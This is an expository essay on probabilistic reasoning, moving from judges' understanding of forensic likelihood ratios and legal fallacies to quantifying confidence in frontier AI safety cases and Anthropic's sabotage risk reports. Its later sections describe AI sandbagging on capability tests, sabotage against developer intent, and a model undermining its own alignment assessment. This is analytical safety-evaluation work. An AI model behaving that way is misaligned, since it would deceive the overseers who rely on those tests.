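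In a later experiment, described in *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals*, 269 detectives, crime scene investigators, prosecutors, lawyers and judges assessed 768 fingerprint reports. Some reports stated a categorical conclusion and others gave a likelihood ratio in words or numbers. The participants got about a quarter of the comprehension questions wrong. The judges in the 2008 experiment got about 39% wrong, but the questions were different, so the lower error rate doesn't show that understanding has improved.

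### Likelihood ratios from psychologists

The most encouraging result comes from *Likelihood ratios in psychological expert opinion, and their reception by professional judges* (Rassin, Arbiyah and colleagues, 2022), which examined whether psychologists who assess witnesses and confessions could report their findings the way forensic scientists do.

In a Dutch drink-driving case, police officers overtook a speeding car at night, and one of them said he saw a man at the wheel. When they reached the car a minute or so later, a sober woman was in the driver's seat and her husband, who had been drinking, was beside her. The police suspected that the couple had swapped places. A psychologist who listed reasons to trust or doubt the officer would be judging who drove the car, which is the court's job. In a similar case, the psychologist Willem Wagenaar instead showed 210 people the female suspect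 under comparably poor conditions, and 116 of them, or 55%, reported seeing a man. Even if an officer would always recognise a male driver as male, the likelihood ratio of his statement would be only 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8.

In one experiment, 39 Dutch judges rated an invented report with likelihood ratios about as highly as one that considered a single hypothesis. In another, Rassin and colleagues considered 79 judges' understanding satisfactory, based on the judges' self-assessments and a test. They conclude that lawyers' dislike and misunderstanding of likelihood ratios "may be surmountable".

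This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the samples were small and a psychologist's opinion about a witness may be easier to follow than a report on the chemistry of tape. The results also depend on the threshold for "good" understanding, which De Keijser and colleagues set at six right answers out of seven and admitted was arbitrary.

### Training and presentation

Before their main experiment, de Keijser and colleagues gave similar reports to more than 300 students of science and law. For the face comparison, 89% accepted the prosecutor's fallacy. Despite their mathematical training, the science students did no better than the law students, and any difference was tiny and favoured the law students. None of the experiments tested jurors, who were the English court's main concern. These students were the closest to lay readers, and the results give little reason to think jurors would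 do better than judges.

Specific training may help. Experts who had taken the NFI's internal course on likelihood ratios recognised the prosecutor's fallacy more often.

| NFI experts who recognised the fallacy | Tape report | Face report |
|---|---|---|
| Had not taken the course | 27% | 7% |
| Had taken the course | 45% | 43% |
| Had taken the course and reported this way themselves (28 people) | 64% | 61% |

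Experts were not randomly assigned to the course, so those who took it may have differed in other ways. Even if the course accounted for the whole difference, most of those who took it still missed the error. Among the judges and lawyers, 45% had attended some course on how experts word conclusions and how courts interpret them, but de Keijser and colleagues found no sign that attendees understood the reports better. The researchers also found that replacing the verbal conclusion with a cross on a line between the two hypotheses made no difference.

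Mackor and Prakken (2026), in *Over voor juristen (on)begrijpelijke rapportages door deskundigen* ("On expert reports that lawyers can and cannot understand"), trace part of the problem to the question that judges ask. A judge wants to know how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, but the expert gives a likelihood ratio, which the judge can easily mistake for that probability. Judges in their training sessions complained that they had to make up the prior odds.

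Mackor and Prakken suggest that experts could sometimes supply a starting value for the prior odds where statistics exist. The deaths of Sally Clark's sons show why this might help. Suppose two cot deaths in a family like hers have a probability of 1 in 850,000, the figure Mackor and Prakken use, and double murder has a probability of 1 in 8.5 million, a figure made up for illustration. An expert who compares "murder" with "no murder" would report a likelihood ratio of 850,000, because two deaths are certain if both children were murdered. The judge must then remember to combine this with the prior odds of murder, which are about 1 to 8.5 million. An expert who compares double murder with double cot death would report prior odds of 1 to 10 and a likelihood ratio of 1, because both hypotheses make the deaths certain. If there are no other explanations, both calculations give odds of 10 to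 1 against murder, but a reader is much more likely to misunderstand "850,000".

Mackor and Prakken call their advice tentative, because researchers still need to test which form of report works best.

### Twelve fallacies in seven categories

Scholars have named many probabilistic fallacies besides the prosecutor's fallacy, often giving the same one several names. In *A Systematic Account of Probabilistic Fallacies in Legal Fact-Finding*, Dahlman (2024) reorganises them into twelve. He includes only errors that break the rules of probability, which excludes factual mistakes such as believing that eyewitnesses are wrong once in a million times. Someone who believes this may still reason correctly from it.

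| Category | Fallacy | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | True positive inversion | Treating the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true as the probability that the hypothesis is true |
| Inversion | False positive inversion | The prosecutor's fallacy |
| Prior probability | Base rate neglect | Ignoring how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence |
| Zero-sum | Mutual increase neglect | Assuming that evidence cannot support two competing hypotheses at once |
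| Zero-sum | False elimination | Treating a hypothesis as proved because one rival has failed, when others remain |
| Reference class | Mismatch neglect | Using a frequency from the wrong group as if it came from the right one |
| Doubling | Double counting | Counting something again that an earlier probability already included |
| Doubling | Double omission | Leaving something out in the belief that an earlier probability included it |
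| Convergent evidence | Convergence neglect | Dismissing items one by one because none is proof on its own |
| Convergent evidence | Product fallacy | Underestimating the combined strength of independent items |
| Convergent evidence | Dependence neglect | Combining related items as if they were independent |
| Link-skipping | Link-skipping | Treating support for an intermediate step as equal support for the final conclusion |

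Dahlman illustrates most of these errors with Swedish rulings, in which judges explain their assessment of the evidence in some detail. The rulings show that trained judges make such errors in real cases, not only in questionnaires. But he chose the rulings as examples and did not try to measure how common each error is.

Some of the errors favour the defence. In 1998 a Swedish appeal court acquitted a man of murdering 16-year-old Malin Lindström. The police had found fibres matching her sweater on scissors in his garage, a hidden bag with knives and the same two kinds of tape the killer had used, and drawings of women tied and wounded as she had been. The court accepted the defence's argument that each item had to meet the standard of proof on its own, an error called convergence neglect. In 2022, after new DNA evidence, a court convicted the man and criticised the appeal court's reasoning.

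Dependence neglect leads to the opposite error, as in the case of Catrine da Costa, whose dismembered body police found in Stockholm in 1984. A couple who ran a photography shop said a customer had brought in a film with pictures of a dismembered body. Both picked the same suspect from a line-up video, and the court thought it highly unlikely that both would have picked him if he was not the customer. But the couple had talked a lot about the customer's appearance, and they spoke to each other between viewings of the video.

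Dahlman gives figures for a similar situation, in which two witnesses see a criminal from the same car and discuss him afterwards. Suppose each has a 10% chance of identifying an innocent suspect. If they are independent, the chance that both do so is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. If the second has a 50% chance of repeating the first one's mistake, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 20. If both would certainly identify a guilty suspect, the combined likelihood ratio is 20, but a reader who overlooks the dependence would use 100. With prior odds of 1 to 20, that reader would put the probability of guilt at 83% instead of 50%.

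Dahlman uses "double counting" for a narrower mistake, which an unclear report can cause. Suppose an expert on shoe marks says the probability of a chance match is 1 in 10,000, meaning a match in size, pattern and wear together. A judge who thinks the figure covers only the wear might count the size and pattern again and arrive at 1 in a million. In a 2017 burglary case, Swedish judges made the reverse mistake. An expert said the wear had no value as evidence, and they took this to mean that the whole shoe mark had none, although its size and pattern matched.

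### Whose DNA it is and how it got there

Link-skipping is especially tempting with DNA because the numbers are so large. A source-level hypothesis is about where a trace came from, such as that the DNA on an object is the defendant's, while an activity-level hypothesis is about what somebody did, such as that the defendant left the DNA while loading a gun. A likelihood ratio for one kind of hypothesis does not measure how strongly the evidence supports the other. For example, a husband's DNA on his murdered wife is almost no evidence of whether he killed her, even if the DNA is certainly his.

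A Swedish murder case that Dahlman describes depended partly on this difference. In 2020 somebody shot a young man at a bus stop in Stockholm, and the DNA on the cartridges matched the defendant's. The defendant said that members of his gang shared guns and that he had handled this one and its ammunition before the murder, so he did not need to deny that the DNA was his.

Suppose the match probability is 1 in a billion, so the likelihood ratio at source level is a billion. Suppose also that the killer had a 0.4 probability of leaving detectable DNA on the cartridges, and that an innocent gang member had a 0.02 probability of having left his there earlier. The likelihood ratio at activity level is then 0.4 ÷ 0.02, or 20. If the odds that the defendant was the killer were 1 to 20 before this evidence, they are now even. A judge who used the billion instead would get odds of 50 million to 1.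 A better DNA test that lowered the match probability to 1 in a trillion would still leave the activity-level ratio at 20.

Besides the cartridges, the police found a jacket like the killer's, with the victim's blood on it, in the apartment where the defendant lived. The trial court convicted him, but the appeal court acquitted him because one of his associates might have been the killer. Dahlman suspects that the appeal judges underestimated the combined strength of the cartridges and the jacket as evidence. The Swedish Supreme Court overturned the acquittal in 2023.

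### Understanding a report and finding its faults

People who can explain what a forensic report concludes may still not notice that the conclusion is unsound. In *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, De Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2026) gave 133 criminal justice professionals one sound and one unsound forensic report in an online questionnaire. The participants' average ratings of the two reports did not differ significantly. Some participants may have spotted the problems, but a court could not assume that the judge or lawyer reading a report would do so.

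The experiment by de Keijser and colleagues points to a similar gap. Most participants recognised a correct paraphrase of the expert's conclusion that the observations fitted one scenario better than the other. But many of these participants also accepted the prosecutor's fallacy as a correct interpretation.

People can also use practical knowledge to spot weaknesses that have little to do with probability theory. One participant called the tape comparison pointless and told the examiner to visit some shops and count how many rolls of tape were blue. This was a good suggestion, because the likelihood ratio depends on how common such tape is.

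All of these experiments used reports on single findings. Someone checking a Bayesian network has no single sentence to test and must also notice missing variables and arrows.

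## A cyber-misuse safety case put into numbers

When an AI developer tests a model's hacking skills and the model does badly, the developer usually treats the result as a reason to think the model is safe to release. Developers often don't write down the argument that connects the two. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), sets it out as an inability argument that developers can adapt. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) then tried to calculate how much confidence to place in part of that argument. With invented inputs of 60% to 90%, they got 17% by one method and 0 by another.

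### From a test score to a claim about risk

The template's main claim is that deploying the model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim covers conventional attacks, and another covers novel attacks, meaning AI-enabled attacks unlike any seen before.

For conventional attacks, the developer first lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. For example, a person without technical expertise might use the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer should test at least the easiest attacks, because an AI that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver proves success by finding a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer also requires that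 the AI not raise a non-expert's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To express this threshold as a score, somebody has to measure how non-experts and apprentices perform with only internet search.

A low score may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts, or gave the model too few tools or too little extra training. The model may also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. The template assumes, without evidence, a sideclaim that weak testing and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model. It also gives no evidence for the sideclaim that conventional and novel attacks cover every possibility, but that one is true by definition, whereas logic doesn't rule out a third way to underestimate a model.

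Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to watch for new ones after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency.

Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters and leave them for a complete safety case to resolve. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks the model fails. A hostile state might have better training data than the testers. Novel attacks might cause damage before anyone responds. A developer also has strong reasons not to withdraw a product from the market.

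The template sets no numerical limit on risk, unlike the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which uses a threshold of one in ten million. Goemans and colleagues thought that nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to such a number. But they suggested attaching a probability to each claim, because the template treats claims as simply true or false. The two positions are consistent, because confidence in a safety claim is different from the risk that the claim describes.

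Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that connects the two:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong

Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe given in a safety case is 1 in 10 million, and reviewers have 95% confidence in the case, which leaves 5% doubt. Suppose also that the chance would be 1 in 1,000 if the case is wrong. The overall chance is then about 1 in 20,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why a reviewer cannot judge a very low risk figure without asking how confident anyone is in the argument behind it.

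### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues filled in the promise about novel attacks with hypothetical details, including a claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this claim: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five days, and the AI goes offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false. A sideclaim states that these steps follow each other without delay.

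They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in critical systems. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for and resolve defeaters, and only then assign probabilities. Each subclaim here has a probability given its evidence, and a sideclaim about whether that evidence is good enough. All the figures are invented.

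| Subclaim | Probability given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Removal within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

At the time, Assurance 2.0 had two rules for combining subclaims. Multiplication assumes that they are independent, and gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. Including 80% confidence that there are no delays between the steps lowers this to 17%. The other rule adds up the doubts, which are 52%, 19% and 44%. They total 115%, so the confidence is 0. This is the lowest confidence compatible with the inputs, whatever the dependence between the subclaims, so it does not show that the claim is false.

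Even the 22% may be too low for the seven-day claim, because it is the probability that every step meets its own deadline. Barrett and colleagues note that finishing one step early leaves more time for the next. If detection took two days and revision took three, the AI could still be offline within a week.

They then asked what it would take to reach 95%. The fragment has seven components: the three judgments about evidence, their three sideclaims and the sideclaim about delays. If all seven have the same confidence *p*, multiplication requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* must be about 99.3%. Summing doubts gives almost the same answer, because each component gets a seventh of the permitted 5% doubt, or about 0.7%. Seven components at 95% would give only 70% confidence in the whole. A complete safety case would be much larger, and with seventy components each would need about 99.93%.

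Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures, especially for predictions about people. To assess the removal subclaim, for example, an expert has to judge whether executives would follow the emergency plan when it costs them money. Assurance 2.0 also requires an assessment of the risk left by any remaining doubt about the monitoring, but nobody can properly assess the risk from novel attacks, which are unknown by definition.

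With multiplication and summing, every extra claim that is in any doubt also lowers the total, so a developer who omits a weak step scores better than one who includes it. Bloomfield and Rushby had already warned that the totals mean little as absolute values, and Barrett and colleagues agree that they are most useful for comparisons. In their example, refuting the doubt about detection would raise the total from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about removal would raise it only to 20%, which is one reason to investigate detection first.

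*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists confidence assessment as a characteristic feature of safety cases in established industries. Practitioners in those industries are sceptical of quantifying confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, in which 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

### A panel of fifty language models

Barrett and colleagues had no time to recruit experts, so they tried using language models to estimate probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their panel was fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. They gave more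 weight in the final estimate to panellists whose answers had stayed stable.

They tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who knows that 40% of such questions resolve as "yes" could answer 40% every time and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's probabilities were in fact less extreme than the human forecasters'.

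The panel, which did not produce the inputs for the seven-day claim, then estimated the probability that each of the template's eight defeaters would prove justified. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth was 19%, for the possibility that a scheming model would get past attempts to draw out its abilities by extra training. Taken at face value, these estimates make the template unlikely to hold as it stands. The most likely defeater has a probability of 73%, so the chance that none of the eight is justified is at most 27%, and it would be about 1 in 3,700 if they were independent. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of these defeaters in a finished case.

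When Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 points. They present this as an advantage over human experts, whose judgments are hard for outsiders to reproduce. However, the fifty panellists share one model and one set of training data, and after the first round they are also given each other's answers. Their agreement is like that of two witnesses who have talked to each other. Running the panel again cannot reveal an error that all the panellists share. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to rely on human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

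### Four relations between subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplication or summing for general use, because both rules work the same way regardless of why an argument has several subclaims. In their December 2025 report, they base the formula on how the subclaims are related.

Diverse subclaims support the same conclusion by different methods. The example is software that must contain no unreachable code, which a developer checks by testing and by static analysis, an automated inspection of the program. If the two methods miss things independently, then

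doubt in the claim = doubt after testing × doubt after static analysis

With 95% and 90% confidence, the doubts are 5% and 10%, their product is 0.5%, and the combined confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying the doubts assumes they are independent, as squaring the cot death figure did in *R v Clark*, so the developer has to justify that assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby show how much it can change the result when the evidence is weak. Two methods that each give 49% confidence yield 74% if they are independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

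Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem, such as a different hazard. The formula weights each part by its share of the risk and adds the results:

confidence = weight₁ × confidence₁ + weight₂ × confidence₂ + …

Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, and we are 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that the system is safe in each part. Weighting each confidence by its share of the risk gives 54 + 28.5 + 8 = 90.5%. This is the probability that the system will cope if exactly one of these situations arises. The probability that it would cope with all of them is at most 80%, the confidence in the least certain part, and would be 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 68%, if the parts were independent. An assessor therefore has to settle which of these the claim means before using the weights.

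A contained subclaim removes only doubts that another subclaim has already removed, so the combined confidence is that of the stronger subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments, but the formula gives a cautious figure for two tests that nobody can show to be independent.

Cumulative subclaims build on one another, and all of them must hold. The formula is the chain rule:

confidence = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

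The seven-day claim belongs here because the developer can revise the safety case only after detecting the attack. Bloomfield and Rushby, who leave out the sideclaim about delays, argue that 48%, 81% and 56% are each already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Multiplying them is then exact and needs no assumption of independence. After the revision, the fragment still gets 22%.

Their report applies all the formulas to one example, with three subclaims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

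| Assumed relation | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, unequal weights | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Contained | The largest of the three | 0.9 |
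| Diverse | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

The report gives 0.865 for unequal weights, but the terms add up to 0.86. The cumulative row uses conditional probabilities for the later subclaims. The same three confidences leave a remaining doubt of anywhere from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending on how they are combined. A reviewer who checks only the inputs would miss the choice of combination method, which matters most. A developer who wants a high figure also has a reason to describe the evidence as diverse.

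### When a second test lowers the total

In the unreachable code example, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% result by their confidence in a sideclaim, which states that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent. With 90% confidence in the sideclaim, the total is 0.9 × 0.995, or 89.5%. They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. Here, adding the second method lowers the total, because testing alone gave 95%.

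Multiplying by 90% treats the claim as if it had no support at all whenever the sideclaim is false. But if testing and static analysis turn out to overlap completely, the developer still has the test results. A full calculation includes that possibility:

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905

On these assumptions the second method raises confidence from 95% to about 99%.

The 89.5% is still correct as a lower limit. One could also defend it by reading the sideclaim more broadly, so that its failure would mean the methods cannot detect unreachable code at all, but the 95% for testing alone would then need a similar discount. Under the formula as it stands, a developer could raise the score by removing the static analysis, and keeping it helps only if confidence in the sideclaim exceeds about 95.5%. This is a serious fault because Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the method partly for comparing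 arguments.

### Counterexamples from NASA

Methods for putting numbers on safety arguments have a poor record. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of them. Five used Bayesian networks, six used alternatives to ordinary probability that keep disbelief separate from lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then varied them to look for implausible results. They found such results for nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example to start from and one had an unsuitable example.

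One common fault was that strong evidence hid missing or contrary evidence. Suppose a safety claim rests on twenty subclaims, with 95% confidence in nineteen and 10% in the last. The average is 91%, even though the system may have an uncontrolled hazard.

Another fault was that the result depended on how the analyst divided the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the analyst splits the stronger one into ten subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. In a third example, from a method based on Bayesian networks, Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

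Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor must judge logical soundness first. Nobody would accept a subclaim with 10% confidence or a hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete, so the assessment would stop before any averaging. Their formula also handles the hazard list example better, because it multiplies by the confidence in the list and would give 0.009%.

This answers the extreme examples well, but it works less well for intermediate cases. An assessor might accept a subclaim at 70% as true, and an average over twenty subclaims would then hide its weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a logical check cannot distinguish a barely acceptable claim from a nearly certain one, and they see this as a reason to have the numbers. The reader then has to look at each subclaim's figure to find the weak one.

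They call the example of the divided subclaim contrived, because splitting one test campaign into ten should lower the confidence that each part provides. Their own formula offers a better defence. If the original subclaim accounts for half the risk, each of its ten parts accounts for a twentieth, and the total stays at 72.5%. The problem comes only from the shortcut of giving every subclaim equal weight, although without that shortcut somebody must justify the weights.

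Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was that the inventors had usually offered an example with a plausible answer, which cannot show that a method is trustworthy. Only two of the twelve methods had any empirical support. For one, 31 master's students assessed arguments by hand, and the method's results differed from theirs by about as much as their repeated assessments differed from each other. But the researchers had adjusted the method using the same data. For the other, 21 safety experts gave their opinions after watching a presentation. Bloomfield and Rushby defend their formulas with derivations and worked examples, which do not meet Graydon and Holloway's demand for controlled experiments or historical studies.

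### What a Bayesian network adds

The formulas cannot represent every kind of dependence, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian networks for the steps where the formulas fail. Their example is software testing, in which a test oracle decides whether the program's output is right. In the argument graph, the claim that the software is correct rests on subclaims that the specification is correct (99%), that the oracle is correct (92%) and that the software passed its tests (97%). The average of the three percentages is 96%.

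But the developers derive both the software and the oracle from the specification. If the specification is wrong, the software and the oracle that should catch the error are both likely to be wrong too. In the network, arrows run from the specification to the software and the oracle, and from both to the test result. The probability tables, which Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air", include these values.

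| | If the specification is correct | If it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Software correct | 99% | 50% |
| Oracle correct | 95% | 2% |

Incorrect software passes its tests 5% of the time if the oracle is correct and 30% of the time if it is not. These figures imply that it passes about 6% of the time when the specification is correct and about 30% of the time when the specification is wrong. The tests are therefore least reliable where the software is most likely to be faulty, and the average of 96% does not reflect this.

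Bloomfield and Rushby then add a variable for how easily someone could test the specification. They report that requiring high testability before testing begins cuts the chance of incorrect software passing from 33% to 13%, but their printed tables give about 14% and 8%. Changing the 30% in the tables to 86% would produce the published results, so the version in their software probably differed from the printed one. The advice about testability still holds with the corrected figures, but a reviewer could find the discrepancy only by recalculating the network.

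Software cannot produce such a network automatically from the argument graph, because the graph omits these dependencies. The specification shaped the oracle, for example, but no arrow connects them because nobody argues from one to the other. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise an earlier method that converts the graph automatically by giving each claim an arrow to the claim above it. The result has the complexity of a Bayesian network but leaves out the dependencies that would justify using one. Someone would also have to add the missing dependencies to the cyber template by hand. Its argument graph shows the choice of tasks and the threshold for passing them as separate claims, but both rely on expert judgment, so an expert who misunderstands how attackers operate could get both wrong.

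The network is partly adapted from one by Bev Littlewood and David Wright, who in 2007 studied "two-legged" arguments that combined testing with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third of what testing alone had left. But they found that a second leg can sometimes reduce confidence even when its evidence is entirely favourable. This can be a correct inference, unlike the fall to 89.5% in the example of the unreachable code. For example, a flawless result may lead an assessor to suspect that the oracle misses failures, which would weaken evidence the assessor had already accepted.

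### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability cannot distinguish between evidence that is evenly balanced and no evidence at all. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, address this with subjective logic, which replaces the probability with three numbers that add up to 1. For *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, they are

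belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With 49 observations for the claim and 49 against it, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. Someone who starts with no preference would give a probability of 50% in both cases, but a regulator might ask for more tests in the first and refuse approval in the second.

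Herd and colleagues assign these three numbers to every claim and item of evidence, and define how the numbers combine along every arrow in the argument graph. Each arrow requires two judgments about the conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if the premise is false. The calculation of 89.5% left out the second judgment. An assessor could use it to record that testing alone still supports the claim when the two methods are not diverse. In their own example, Herd and colleagues cautiously assume that the conclusion is false if the premise is false.

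That example has three items of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The main claim gets a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even if all the evidence were certain, belief in the main claim would reach only 0.86, because each step of inference is itself uncertain.

Several of the method's rules assume that items of evidence come from separate sources. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, for instance when several measurements use the same data set or AI model, but they leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work. Larger arguments also require more judgments, and they cite a study in which the main concerns about such methods were the extra effort and the lack of guidance.

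### The conjunction problem in legal proof

Lawyers and philosophers knew about the problem with the seven-day claim long before AI safety cases existed. In a civil claim, the claimant usually has to prove several elements on the balance of probabilities. Suppose these are that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused an accident, and that the accident caused the claimant's injury. If each has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, the probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34. The claimant has then proved each element, even though the three are probably not all true.

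The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this a central objection to probabilistic theories of proof in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). He argued that courts let a claimant win by proving each element, and that if they multiplied the elements' probabilities instead, claims with many elements would be almost impossible to prove. He concluded that legal proof does not follow the ordinary mathematics of probability, and proposed a different scale that grades a conclusion by how well it has survived relevant tests. On that scale, a combination of claims is as well supported as its weakest claim.

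One reply is that the elements of a real claim are rarely independent. If the first element has a probability of 0.7, and the second and third each have a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the joint probability is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.57, and the claimant wins. But proving each element still does not guarantee proof of the whole claim, because three elements that each have a probability of 0.7 can have a joint probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

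The statistician Philip Dawid replied that a combined claim also starts from a lower probability. If each element begins at 0.5, all three together begin at 0.125. Evidence that raises each element to 0.7 multiplies the odds on each element by 2.3 and the odds on the combination by 3.7, so it supports the whole more strongly than it supports any part. This makes the result seem less paradoxical, but the combination is still more likely false than true.

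The law professors Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that courts choose between whole explanations rather than adding up elements. Edward Cheng, also a law professor, gives a probabilistic version in which the claimant's account has to be more probable than each rival account separately. In the example, the claimant's account has a probability of 0.34, and the strongest rivals, in which exactly one element fails, have 0.15 each. The claimant wins under Cheng's test, although the rivals together have a probability of 0.66. Under Lord Justice Toulson's approach in *Nulty v Milton Keynes*, the claimant would lose, because 0.34 is below one half.

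The simplest reply is to accept that if the joint probability is 0.34, the defendant is probably not liable and should win, even though courts usually assess each element separately. Cohen thought this unfair to claimants with complicated cases. That objection is much weaker for a safety case, because a developer has no comparable right to succeed with a long argument. On Cohen's scale, the seven-day claim would be as well supported as its weakest step, detection, at 48%. But late removal can leave a dangerous model online even when detection works, so a regulator judging the whole procedure needs a probability that includes the other steps.

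## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports and their outside reviewers

The seven-day claim used invented probabilities and described an invented emergency plan. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published arguments about the sabotage risk of models it actually runs. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models, has publicly reviewed them. METR agreed with the first report that the risk was very low. In later reviews, it found one conclusion poorly supported and doubted whether Anthropic's models were still below one of the company's warning thresholds.

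### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's first report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and against its developer's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) summarises its conclusion that the company's deployed models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of contributing substantially to a later catastrophe through sabotage. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the report took six months of work and drew on information from hundreds of people. Its 60 pages cover nine representative pathways from a model's actions to catastrophic harm.

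An inability argument like the cyber template would not have been enough for the pilot, because Bowman thought that today's models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The pilot also had to address whether the models would try to cause harm and whether anyone would stop them. Researchers call these three lines of argument capability, alignment and control.

The pilot report had low stakes when it appeared because Anthropic (2025) had determined that Claude Opus 4 did not cross the capability threshold that would require such an argument. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, sets that threshold. The report was practice for models that would cross it.

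Anthropic asked for two reviews, one from its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one from METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that the company supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. The review also notes that Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models within a specified scope. This scope is a sideclaim, because the argument covers a new model only if it resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. METR agreed with the risk assessment and called its access and Anthropic's openness about redactions a major improvement on what developers had offered before.

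### Whether a model could undermine its own assessment

The next report in the series, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, shows more clearly how the alignment part of the argument works. Its first three claims are about what to expect of the model before testing, what the alignment assessment found, and whether the model could have undermined that assessment.

The first claim acts like a prior probability. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing models with coherent or subtle misalignment. The second claim rests on tests before release, from which Anthropic concluded that the model had no dangerous coherent goals. The third is an inability argument within the larger argument, supported partly by the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. It has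 the same role as the credibility variable in Fenton and colleagues' Simonshaven network, because a clean test result is weak evidence if the model could have arranged it.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the third claim. Suppose the prior probability that a model has dangerous goals is 5%. A harmless model has a 95% chance of a clean assessment. A dangerous one has a 10% chance if it cannot undermine the assessment and a 95% chance if it can.

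| Confidence that a dangerous model could not undermine the assessment | Probability of dangerous goals after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 0% | 5% |

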